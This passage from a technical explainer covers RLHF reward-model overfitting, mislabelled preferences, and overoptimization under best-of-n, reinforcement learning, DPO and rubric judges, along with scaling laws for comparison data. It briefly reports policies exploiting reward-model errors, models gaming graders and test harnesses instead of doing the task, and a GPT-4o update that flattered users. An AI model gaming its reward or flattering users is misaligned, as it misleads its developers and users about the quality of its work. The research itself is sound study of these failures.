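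The theory explains these experiments less well than it seems to. It requires $\beta$ times the number of label updates to stay far below 1, but the experiments used $\beta = 0.7$, which breaks that condition in the first epoch. After three updates, the original human label has less than 3% of the weight. In practice, the method looks closer to training the model on its own early predictions, made before it had time to memorise the data. This can still be useful, but only if those predictions are good. The team also found it helpful to return to the best saved version of the model at the end of each epoch, since one round of bad labels could hurt the model.

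### Extreme scores inside the network

A reward model reads a prompt and an answer and produces a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers. The final layer turns this into one score by taking a weighted sum. The score can be written as a product of three quantities,

$$r = \|W\| \cdot \|h\| \cdot \cos\psi$$

where $\|W\|$ is the length of the weight vector, $\|h\|$ is the length of the hidden state and $\psi$ is the angle between them. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*, found that $\|W\|$ starts near 1 and stays there during training. The pressure for ever larger gaps therefore falls on the hidden states. The difference between the chosen and rejected answers' hidden states grew with each epoch and became more uneven, with a long tail of very large values. An answer in that tail can get an extreme score without being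 especially good or bad.

They call the resulting failure "over-optimization" and define it as accuracy that rises on the training data and on new answers of the same kind, but stalls or falls on new prompts or on answers by new models. Gao and colleagues used the word for a failure of the policy, which happens later, when a policy is trained. The definition also covers two different problems in the reward model. Failure on new prompts from the same pool is overfitting, while failure on answers from unfamiliar models is a failure to generalise to a different source, which can occur without overfitting.

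Hong and colleagues trained reward models on 51,200 comparisons of answers by 17 language models, using a large reward model called ArmoRM as the gold standard. They measured agreement with ArmoRM's rankings using Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly. An ordinary reward model scored 0.705 on new prompts, but 0.587 when the answers came from four models not represented in the training data.

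Their remedy adds a penalty on the average reward in each training batch:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}} + \lambda\,\bar r^{\,2}$$

Here $\bar r$ is the mean score of all the chosen and rejected answers in the batch, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This penalty, called batch-wise sum-to-zero regularisation, pushes the average score towards zero, since the Bradley-Terry loss does not constrain that average.

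It is less obvious why this penalty should also shrink the spread of rewards. Hong and colleagues say that it pushes back on each answer in proportion to that answer's reward, but differentiating the formula shows that it pushes equally on every answer in the batch, in proportion to the batch average. A pair with rewards of +50 and −50 adds nothing to the penalty. Averaged over random batches, the penalty is the sum of two terms: the squared overall mean reward, and the variance of the pairs' average rewards divided by the number of pairs in the batch. It therefore discourages an extreme reward only if the other answer in the pair doesn't balance it.

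The penalty helped in the tests, whatever the reason. Hidden states varied less in length, and the penalised models agreed best with the gold standard on all four combinations of familiar and unfamiliar prompts and answers. Two other variants support the diagnosis that reward gaps grow too large. A loss that gives no further benefit for widening the gap past a fixed size sometimes beat the ordinary loss, and one that pushes the gap even wider was consistently less accurate.

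At a larger scale, the benefit looks more like a trade-off. Hong and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model on 80,000 synthetic preference pairs and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that sorts pairs by difficulty.

| Penalty strength $\lambda$ | Hard pairs | Normal pairs | Easy pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.8% | 74.0% | 88.4% | 70.1% |
| 0.001 | 52.1% | 73.5% | 85.0% | 70.2% |
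| 0.01 | 55.7% | 72.5% | 81.9% | 70.0% |

Overall accuracy barely changed, because gains on hard pairs offset losses on easy ones. Hong and colleagues argue that this trade-off is worthwhile, because the benchmark's developers found that accuracy on hard pairs best predicts the quality of the trained policy, while accuracy on easy pairs predicts almost nothing. The policy that Hong and colleagues trained with $\lambda = 0.001$ mildly supports this. On AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4 judges the answers and a correction removes the advantage of length, its win rate was 9.0%, against 8.4% with the ordinary reward model and 2.6% before reinforcement learning. Its answers were also 39% shorter than those of the policy trained with the ordinary reward model.

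### Wrong labels

A reward model can overfit by memorising mistaken labels, which are common in preference data. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), a different group from the HelpSteer3 team, tried to find these mistakes. They trained an ensemble of ten reward models on Anthropic's data, each with the comparisons in a different order, and used it only to audit the labels. For each comparison, they averaged the ten gaps between the chosen and rejected answers' scores, and called this average the preference strength.

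For about 25% of the training pairs, the strength was negative, meaning that the models on average scored the rejected answer higher, even though they had trained on that label. In one such pair, the prompt was about how to study for a test efficiently, and the labeller had chosen "That's a tough one" over a paragraph of sensible advice. The 25% share is close to the error rate implied by the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers, which is about one label in four. The match may be partly luck, because the 25% surely includes some correct labels and misses some wrong ones.

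Wang and colleagues checked the measure against GPT-4's judgements on validation data. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of the 500 strongest pairs, 54.4% of pairs with a strength near zero, and 16.4% of the 500 weakest. They also sorted the training data by strength and trained a separate reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two weakest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. Reversing the labels in the two weakest tenths made those pairs useful for training.

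When a label is doubtful rather than wrong, Wang and colleagues replace it with a soft label, as in the calculation above. Soft labels also helped where the original labels were most reliable, because clean labels alone don't prevent overfitting. On the strongest tenth of pairs, the training loss fell rapidly to zero while the held-out loss rose, apparently because the model could tell the responses in such pairs apart by superficial patterns. With soft labels, the training loss could not reach zero, and the model did much better on held-out data.

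The finished policy improved more on harmlessness than on helpfulness. With GPT-4 as judge, a policy trained after reversing the weakest 10% of labels beat the baseline on 66% of harmlessness prompts and lost on 10%. On helpfulness prompts, it won 20% and lost 20%. Another policy used soft labels combined with a margin, which trains the reward model to leave a wider score gap between two responses when the preference is stronger. It won 69% and lost 7% on harmlessness, and won 24% and lost 16% on helpfulness.

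Correcting labels by this vote works only if training stops before the models memorise their data, since a fully overfitted model would reproduce every label, including the wrong ones. All ten models were trained on labels from the same people, so if most labellers share a bias, the vote will reproduce it and reverse the labels of the few who got it right. A label can also be in the minority because tastes differ, and reversing it then deletes a real preference.

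### When longer really is better

A reward model can also be badly wrong without having overfitted, as in the earlier case where longer answers are better throughout the training data. Suppose quality rises by one point per 100 words up to 300 words, the length of the longest answer labellers see, then falls at the same rate. A reward model trained on these answers learns to give one point per 100 words.

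The reward model's training and held-out losses match, and neither could be lower. But suppose a 300-word answer has a true score of 3 and a 900-word answer has a true score of −3, so nearly everyone prefers the short one. The reward model scores them 3 and 9, so it predicts that an equally large majority prefers the long one.

By the definition at the start of this section, this is not overfitting, and the remedies above don't fix it. Early stopping and soft labels may make the model less confident by flattening the slope, but it still scores longer answers higher. Reversing suspicious labels doesn't help, because no label is wrong. A million more comparisons from the same source would only reinforce the rule. Zhu and colleagues allow for this, saying that their method addresses variance in the preference data and that bias may contribute to the same failures.

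The narrow definition excludes such cases, so it separates errors that more of the same data would fix from errors that need different data. Hong and colleagues use a wider definition and include unfamiliar answers in their tests. Every reward model fails on some unfamiliar input, so under the wider definition, whether a model counts as overfit would depend on which inputs the tester chose.

In practice, the two kinds of error mix. The much shorter answers in Hong and colleagues' experiment suggest that part of an ordinary reward model's bias towards long answers comes from how it was fitted, and that regularisation can reduce it. *reWordBench* (2025), which tests reward models on transformed versions of their inputs, similarly found that a reward model regularised with paraphrases lost less accuracy under the transformations, even some unlike paraphrasing. The exception was safety prompts,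 probably because the training data contained no explicit examples of them.

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, still list length among the shortcuts that mislead reward models, along with phrasing and style. They argue that label smoothing and similar methods treat only the symptoms. Instead, they build the score from a small number of non-negative factors, hoping that misleading ones will drop out. That could work where the data contain some long, bad answers to distinguish length from quality. The data in the example above contain none, so the only solution is to have people compare answers of more than 300 words.

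## When the policy exploits the reward model's errors

Overoptimization happens when the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the true quality of its answers stalls or falls. It can happen even if the reward model has not overfit. Held-out accuracy measures how well the reward model judges answers that earlier models wrote, but training pushes the policy towards new answers with high scores. Some of those answers are good, but others score highly because the reward model misjudges them.

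Lambert's *Lecture 9* describes overoptimization as a problem with the measure, not with generalisation. That distinction is a little too sharp, since a reward model that misjudges unfamiliar answers has failed to generalise.

An invented example shows how small the fault can be. Suppose the true quality of a model's answers follows a standard normal distribution, and a reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 answers exactly right. The remaining one contains some phrase that earns it an enormous score, although its true quality is −3. With noise-free labels, the reward model ranks 99.8% of pairs correctly, in training and held-out data alike, so it hasn't overfitted. Best-of-$n$ then gives these results:

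| Answers sampled | Chance of picking a faulty answer | Average true quality of the pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.0 |
| 10 | 1% | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 63% | −0.7 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | −3.0 |

A held-out set of 1,000 pairs would contain about two pairs with a faulty answer, which a developer could easily mistake for labelling errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the effect to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

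Real reward models have faults of this kind. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes one that accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that approved of nearly anything users told it, and withdrew the update three days later. Lambert writes that a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had outweighed the main rewards in training. Offline benchmarks looked good and users in A/B tests preferred the new version. Expert testers thought it felt off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy before release. The labels probably contributed to the problem, since people reward flattery.

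### Two curves

Gao and colleagues measured the rise and fall with the gold and proxy reward models described earlier. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. Writing $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they found that these formulas fitted the gold reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

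The coefficient $\alpha$ describes the early improvement, and $\beta$ describes how strongly the gains turn into losses. (This $\beta$ is again unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty.) Both coefficients differ between the two methods.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.2$ for best-of-$n$, the gain is $d - 0.2d^2$. Its slope, $1 - 0.4d$, is zero at $d = 2.5$, so the gain peaks at 1.25, at a KL divergence of $d^2 = 6.25$ nats. Reaching that divergence takes about 1,400 samples. The gain falls back to zero at $d = 5$.

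If $\beta$ halves to 0.1, the peak moves to $d = 5$ and the gain doubles to 2.5. The divergence at the peak quadruples to 25 nats, and best-of-$n$ would need about 200 billion samples to reach it. Nobody would sample that many, so in practice best-of-$n$ with this reward model would never reach the decline.

The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the peak is at about 2.7, for a gain of 1.4. Halving $\beta$ moves it to about 20, a KL divergence of roughly 400 nats, and raises the gain to 5. The estimate is only illustrative at such a large $d$, but it shows how much a slightly more robust reward model could help.

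Larger proxies did better in both cases. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $\alpha$ for every proxy size, so the advantage of larger proxies in the fitted curves came entirely from a smaller $\beta$.

The best-of-$n$ formula has passed a stricter test than the reinforcement learning formula. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at $d = 0$, so it must be wrong near that point.

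Reinforcement learning also used far more KL divergence than best-of-$n$ for the same improvement. Some changes to the policy affect neither the proxy nor the gold reward but still add to the divergence. A safe number of nats for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score instead, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score.

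They also compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same size.

The scores of individual answers vary erratically, even though the averages are smooth. One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With 10 samples, a 12-million-parameter proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100 samples, it picked an answer about a tornado, which had a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it picked an explanation of potholes, which the gold model wrongly scored higher than the sponge, at 0.55.

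*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimization rely on such simulations.

### More comparisons or more epochs

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. Above that, more data gave higher gold scores and less overoptimization, and larger reward models generally improved faster.

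Small datasets might fail only because they allow too few training steps. To check, Gao and colleagues trained reward models for four epochs on the same data, and others for one epoch on four times as much. A reward model that guesses, giving each of two responses a 50% chance of being preferred, has a loss of 0.693.

| Training data | Held-out loss | Improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.686 | 0.007 |
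| 2,000 comparisons, 4 epochs | 0.684 | 0.009 |
| 8,000 comparisons, 1 epoch | 0.655 | 0.038 |

The extra epochs didn't raise the gold score, but the extra comparisons raised it substantially. So the small datasets lacked information that repeating them didn't supply. The contrast may be unusually sharp because Gao and colleagues deliberately chose dataset sizes on either side of the threshold.

The figure of 2,000 shouldn't be treated as a constant. Larger reward models didn't need much less data than small ones to cross the threshold. This contradicted other findings inside OpenAI, and Gao and colleagues suspected it was an artefact of their setup. Noisy human labels would presumably raise the threshold, and better pretrained models would lower it. Gao and colleagues also found no clean formula linking $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to the amount of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*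 has since tried to provide one based on the number of comparisons.

Label noise makes overoptimization worse. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), which simulated annotators with language models, found that random label flips accounted for most of the effect under best-of-$n$. The lowest flip rate tested that produced overoptimization was 25%. But Gao and colleagues still saw gold scores fall with noise-free labels, so cleaner labels alone won't prevent overoptimization.

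### The KL penalty as early stopping

Most of Gao and colleagues' runs used no KL penalty. Adding one made no measurable difference to the gold score at a given divergence. A stronger penalty only made the policy settle closer to its starting point, much as stopping the run early would have. The penalised policies got higher proxy scores at the same divergence, so the gap between proxy and gold was wider. Gao and colleagues caution that this result could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters.

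If the penalty only works like early stopping, it is still useful, because stopping before true quality peaks is much better than going far past the peak. But the penalty doesn't make the reward model's errors any less harmful at a given distance from the initial policy. It also doesn't show where the peak is, since the proxy score keeps rising smoothly through it.

Lambert describes an inexpensive check that Anthropic tried. The team split its preference data in half, trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half, optimised a policy against one of them and scored it with both. A widening gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to one half of the data. Errors common to both halves, such as a bias toward long answers, do not produce a gap.

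### Goodhart's law

Overoptimization is an instance of Goodhart's law, popularly worded as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Gao and colleagues use an existing classification to distinguish several ways this happens.

The mildest is regressional. Suppose the proxy score is $\hat X = X + Z$, where $X$ is the true reward and $Z$ is an independent error, both normally distributed with mean zero. The expected true reward of an answer with proxy score $\hat x$ is

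$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid \hat X = \hat x] = \hat x \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(X)}{\operatorname{Var}(X) + \operatorname{Var}(Z)}$$

If the signal and the noise have equal variance, the fraction is one half. A proxy gain of 3 then means an expected true gain of 1.5, and a proxy gain of 6 means an expected true gain of 3, with noise accounting for the rest. The expected true gain is always smaller than the proxy gain, but it never falls as the proxy gain grows, so this form can't produce a hump.

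Gao and colleagues attribute the hump mainly to the extremal form, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce answers unlike any in the training data, where the link between score and quality is weaker. Ever longer answers are an example. In their reading, the regressional form reduces $\alpha$ and the extremal form accounts for most of $\beta$. This interpretation of the curves is plausible, but they didn't test it separately.

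Gao et al. also mention an adversarial form of overoptimization, in which the policy actively manipulates the proxy reward model. They thought their models were too weak to do this and warned that the fitted scaling laws might break down with stronger ones. Lambert sees the same problem today in models that exploit graders and test harnesses instead of doing the task.

Even independent errors can do more damage if they are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls slowly as its size grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a KL penalty then offers little protection. Suppose the chance of an error larger than $t$ under the reference policy is $1/t^2$. A policy that writes answers with errors above 1,000 one time in 100 raises its average proxy score by at least 10, with a KL divergence from the reference policy of only about 0.08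 nats. If it instead writes answers with errors above 100,000 one time in 10,000, the gain is still at least 10, but the divergence falls to about 0.001 nats. Nearly all the answers are unchanged in both cases, so the true quality hardly changes.

Kwa and colleagues prove that the true reward can grow without limit as the penalty weakens if the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. They tested two open reward models and found scores consistent with light tails, but they say the independence assumption seems to fail in practice.

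If the reward model's error is independent of answer quality, a method that only favours the starting model's higher-scoring answers can't make average quality worse than it was at the start, because a better answer is always at least as likely to score highly. So when optimisation leaves a policy worse than the model it started from, the errors must be linked to quality, as in the opening example, where the overrated answers were also bad.

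An imperfect proxy therefore doesn't guarantee a decline in true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simplest example, a proxy that adds the same constant to every true reward. This proxy scores every answer wrongly but does no harm under best-of-$n$. Khalaf and colleagues list four ways the true reward can change as $n$ grows: it can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall steadily. They prove that the true reward under best-of-$n$ changes direction at most once, and use this to search for the best $n$.

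The theorem is stated for any bounded true reward, but it doesn't hold that generally. Suppose an answer is good if its proxy score lies between the 40th and 80th percentiles or in the top 1%, and worthless otherwise. A single sample is good 41% of the time. The sample with the highest proxy score is good 50% of the time when chosen from 2, 18% when chosen from 15, and 63% when chosen from 100. The result holds if average true quality changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. That may often be roughly true, but a developer who finds a peak can't be certain that it is the only one.

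### Training without a separate reward model

Since the trouble comes from optimising against a reward model, it is tempting to do without one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on the comparisons themselves. It starts from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty and solves it for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

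Here $\beta$ is again the strength of the KL penalty. The last term cancels when we compare two answers to the same prompt, so we can substitute this expression directly into the Bradley-Terry loss and use the policy as its own reward model.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the problem remains. They trained models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, each with seven penalty strengths. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As the divergence grew, the win rate rose and then fell for all three methods.

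With weak penalties, most runs peaked about a quarter of the way through the first epoch. The models hadn't yet seen any comparison twice, so repetition can't explain the decline that followed. The smallest model deteriorated almost at once. The largest was more robust, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. Penalising length changed the curve, but performance still rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in $d$, the general form of the best-of-$n$ formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but don't determine the exact shape of the curve.

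Rafailov and colleagues explain the failure with a small example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the dataset contains two comparisons: one person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. The DPO loss depends only on the ratio of the probabilities the policy gives those two answers. A policy that gives each of them half the probability minimises the loss, but so does one that gives nearly all the probability to the third answer, which nobody has judged, and splits the rest equally between the first two. Real datasets leave almost every possible answer unjudged, and the loss does not prevent the policy from shifting probability to those answers.

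This was still an open problem in 2026. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out that validation loss is an unreliable guide to when to stop training, because it only loosely tracks the quality of the model's output. They propose an ensemble as a remedy.

### Rubrics and judges

Policies overoptimize rubrics too. In *MetaRubric* (2026), an 8-billion-parameter model trained on health questions earned rising rewards from a small judge (a language model that applies the rubric), while its scores from a panel of three stronger judges fell. The small judge sometimes gave credit for information that the answer didn't contain.

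A rubric can also be a poor target even when the judge applies it correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight went to items that reward an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% to items about correctness or things to avoid. During training, satisfaction of the first group rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while satisfaction of the second fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) tested rubric-trained policies on unfamiliar tasks and found the same rise and decay that Gao and colleagues reported.

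Another recent kind of reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained such judges to imitate a 32-billion-parameter gold judge of short stories. Some gave only a verdict, and others reasoned in writing first. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed validation set at every size. But when judges were used to pick between fresh pairs of stories from a policy in training, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight settings.

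Training a reasoning judge for longer could also make the resulting policy worse. A checkpoint of one judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later checkpoint with 82.3%. In another run, the policy trained with a reasoning judge reached a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 of a policy whose judge had received no special training. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had already found only a weak link between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy. One likely reason, argued in *Chasing the Tail* (2025), is that accuracy among the best answers matters most, and those answers are a small part of an ordinary validation set.

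Two of Raychev and colleagues' results differ from what Gao and colleagues saw in 2022. With reasoning judges, the largest policy peaked at about step 130, much sooner than the next largest, which peaked at step 320, and the other smaller policies. It may only have learned faster, since Gao and colleagues compared policies by divergence, not steps. In a separate test with a verdict-only judge, the weakest of five penalties gave the highest gold rating, so those runs had probably not reached the point where a stronger penalty would help.

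The comparison between the two kinds of judge is less secure than the seven-out-of-eight count suggests. The gold judge gives only verdicts, so it may share preferences with the verdict-only judges. The two kinds were also trained differently. A different language model preferred the verdict-only side's stories in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance. In one setting, 94% of the stories from that side's top-rated policy began with the same line.

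## How the number of comparisons limits the achievable gain

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the true reward grows with the number of comparisons. Ali Aouad, Aymane El Gadarri and Vivek Farias of MIT propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, from September 2026. Suppose a developer has $M$ comparisons and lets the policy move at most $K$ nats of KL divergence from its starting point. The largest possible gain in true reward then grows roughly as

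$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

The smaller of the two quantities limits the achievable gain. The number of comparisons enters as the square root of its logarithm, so the returns on extra data fall quickly.

### Picking from the answers people have compared

The theory describes a simple selection problem. There is a large stock of possible answers, and each has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. (This $\sigma$ has nothing to do with the logistic function of earlier sections.) Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. People compare $M$ pairs, which the developer has to choose in advance without knowing the rewards. The starting policy also knows nothing about rewards, so its answers are average. The trained policy uses the labels to pick better ones, and its gain $\Delta$ is the improvement over that average.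 Aouad and colleagues prove that

$$\Delta \;\le\; \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The starting policy's rewards follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. Raising their average by $\Delta$ requires a KL divergence of at least $\Delta^2/2\sigma^2$ nats from the starting policy, and shifting the whole distribution to the right achieves this minimum. If the divergence is limited to $K$ nats, the average reward can therefore rise by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

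The data limit the gain because $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ different answers. Rewards are independent, so the labels carry no information about any other answer, and picking an uncompared answer gains nothing on average. About $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt. The proof assumes the policy has access to their true rewards, which is more information than any labels could provide. Even then, the policy can only pick the best of about $2pM$ random draws, and the best of $N$ normal draws is on average at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log N}$ above the mean. The extra 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an uncompared answer.

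Label noise affects how close a developer can get to this limit but not the limit itself, because the proof replaces the labels with the truth. To show that the limit is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues take about $\sqrt{2M}$ answers and compare every pair once. Noise-free labels give a complete ranking. With noisy labels, ranking answers by their share of wins approximates this ranking well if $M$ is large. The resulting gain has the same form as the limit, but with $p\sqrt{2M}$ inside the logarithm.

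For fixed $p$ and very large $M$, the guaranteed gain and the limit differ by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. This factor is larger for datasets of ordinary size. With $p=1$ and 1,000 comparisons, the construction ranks 44 answers, the best of which is about $2.2\sigma$ above average, while the limit is $3.9\sigma$. With $p=0.01$, the guarantee requires at least 80,000 comparisons.

### What more data is worth

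The table gives the limit set by the data and the KL divergence at which that limit becomes tighter than the one set by $K$.

| Comparisons | Largest gain, $p=1$ | Largest gain, $p=0.01$ | Matching KL, $p=1$ | Matching KL, $p=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.90σ | 2.47σ | 7.6 nats | 3.0 nats |
| 10,000 | 4.45σ | 3.26σ | 9.9 nats | 5.3 nats |
| 100,000 | 4.94σ | 3.90σ | 12.2 nats | 7.6 nats |
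| 1,000,000 | 5.39σ | 4.45σ | 14.5 nats | 9.9 nats |

Increasing the number of comparisons from 1,000 to 1 million raises the limit by 38% when $p=1$. At the $5.60 per comparison estimated earlier for copywriters, the cost rises from $5,600 to $5.6 million. When $p=0.01$, the limit is lower at both sizes, but the same increase in data raises it by 80%, because the first 1,000 comparisons include only about 20 answers relevant to any one prompt.

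The parameter $p$ represents generalisation, or how far a judgement on one prompt helps with another. The limit depends on $p$ and $M$ only through their product, so 1,000 comparisons that help everywhere give the same limit as 100,000 that each help on one prompt in 100. If $p$ is so small that $2pM$ is well below 1, the limit grows roughly as $\sqrt{M}$, and doubling the data raises it by about 40%. More comparisons therefore help most when the reward model generalises poorly, and a better pretrained network could replace a good deal of labelling.

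The formula also suggests optimising until $K$ is roughly $\log(pM)$. A policy with $K$ well below this leaves some of the information in the labels unused, and increasing $K$ well beyond it can't raise the limit. With ten times as many comparisons, $K$ can usefully rise by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-$n$ means about ten times as many samples. The table's values don't apply to reinforcement learning, which needs far more divergence for the same gain.

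The theory puts an upper bound on the peak in true reward but doesn't explain the decline after it. To show that the gain is attainable, Aouad and colleagues use an ideal reward model that scores each answer by its expected true reward given the labels. For any policy, the average score from this model equals the expected true reward, so optimising too far brings no benefit but does no harm. The decline comes from the errors of real reward models, which the theory doesn't cover.

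### Testing the formula

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot-comparison site, about a third of them on coding, and sampled 600 answers to each from a small language model. They paired the answers so that none appeared twice, which gave 300 comparisons per prompt. They then trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters for one pass on 600 to 300,000 comparisons.

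For the test, they scored 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They ran best-of-$n$ for many values of $n$ and recorded the highest average gold reward that each proxy reached. They also tried "tilting", which reweights the sampled answers by the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. They then fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to the peaks. The table gives the share of the variation ($R^2$) that each of three choices of $f$ explains.

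| Proxy size | Labels | Method | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | Best-of-$n$ | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 |
| 0.6 billion | Noise-free | Tilting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 |
| 0.6 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 |
| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Best-of-$n$ | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 |
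| 1.7 billion | Noisy | Tilting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 |

The data clearly rule out growth as fast as $\sqrt M$, but they distinguish much less clearly between $\sqrt{\log M}$ and $\log M$. For the smallest proxy, $\log M$ fits slightly better in both noisy rows, but statistical tests couldn't separate the two forms in any of its four rows. For larger proxies with noise-free labels, the tests favoured $\sqrt{\log M}$, which had an $R^2$ of 0.989 at 1.7 billion parameters and about 0.97 at 4 billion. The "97% to 99%" in the paper's abstract covers only the noise-free runs.

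The choice between the two forms makes little difference to a developer deciding how much data to buy. If both curves pass through the same points at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, a further hundredfold increase adds 59% of the rise between those points under $\sqrt{\log M}$ and 74% under $\log M$.

The link between theory and experiment is looser than these fits suggest. In the theory, a comparison gives information only about the two answers in it. None of the test answers had appeared in a training comparison, so taken literally the theory predicts no gain. The training pairs also never shared an answer. In the theory, such pairs can support a gain of at most $0.56\sigma$, however many there are, because nothing shows which pair's winner is better. The whole gain in the experiment therefore came from the network's ability to generalise from one text to another, which the theory reduces to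 $p$. The square-root-log curve is best treated as an experimental pattern that the theory suggested but only loosely explains.

The experiment has other limits. The labels all came from one reward model. In the noisy runs, 33.6% of them were flipped, about twice the error rate estimated earlier for InstructGPT's labellers. The team didn't train a policy, and they picked the best $n$ using the gold scores, which a real developer wouldn't have. They increased $M$ by raising the number of prompts from 2 to 1,000, so the results don't show what more comparisons on the same prompts would achieve. Both the theory and the experiment fix the pairs in advance, so a developer who chooses each comparison based on earlier labels might do better.

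### Which answers the comparisons cover

The achievable gain depends on which answers are compared as well as on the number of comparisons. Liu, Shi and Sun point out that comparisons can only identify the parts of a reward model that affect differences between answers. If the two answers in every pair are equally polite, no number of labels will show how much people value politeness. If training then makes the policy ruder or more polite, the reward model's score for that change is a guess.

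Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, turned this into a theorem, a year before their work on data smoothing. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of $d$ known features. A cautious method, described below, then falls short of the best policy by at most about

$$\sqrt{\frac{d}{M}} \times (\text{coverage term})$$

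The coverage term is small if the compared pairs differ in the features that matter for the best policy's answers, and large if they barely differ in them. With good coverage, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves the shortfall. This result measures something different from the square-root-log law, which looks much less favorable. Here the best policy is fixed, and the developer approaches it by learning $d$ weights. In Aouad and colleagues' theory, there are no shared features, and each new comparison can only bring new answers into consideration.

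An example from the proof resembles the three-answer bandit described earlier, except that the answers now share features. The example has four answers and two features, the first worth −1 and the second 0.1.

| Answer | First feature | Second feature | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | −0.9 |
| B | Yes | No | −1.0 |
| C | No | No | 0 |
| D | No | Yes | 0.1 |

People compare A with B in all but one of the comparisons, and B with C once. Nobody sees D, but it differs from C only in the second feature, just as A differs from B, so the many labels on A and B also show that D is slightly better than C. Only the single comparison of B with C gives information about the first feature, so more comparisons of A with B don't help. With probability 0.27 the labeller prefers B, and an ordinary fit then wrongly rewards the first feature. As a result, the policy picks A or B, whose true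 reward is at least 1 lower than D's.

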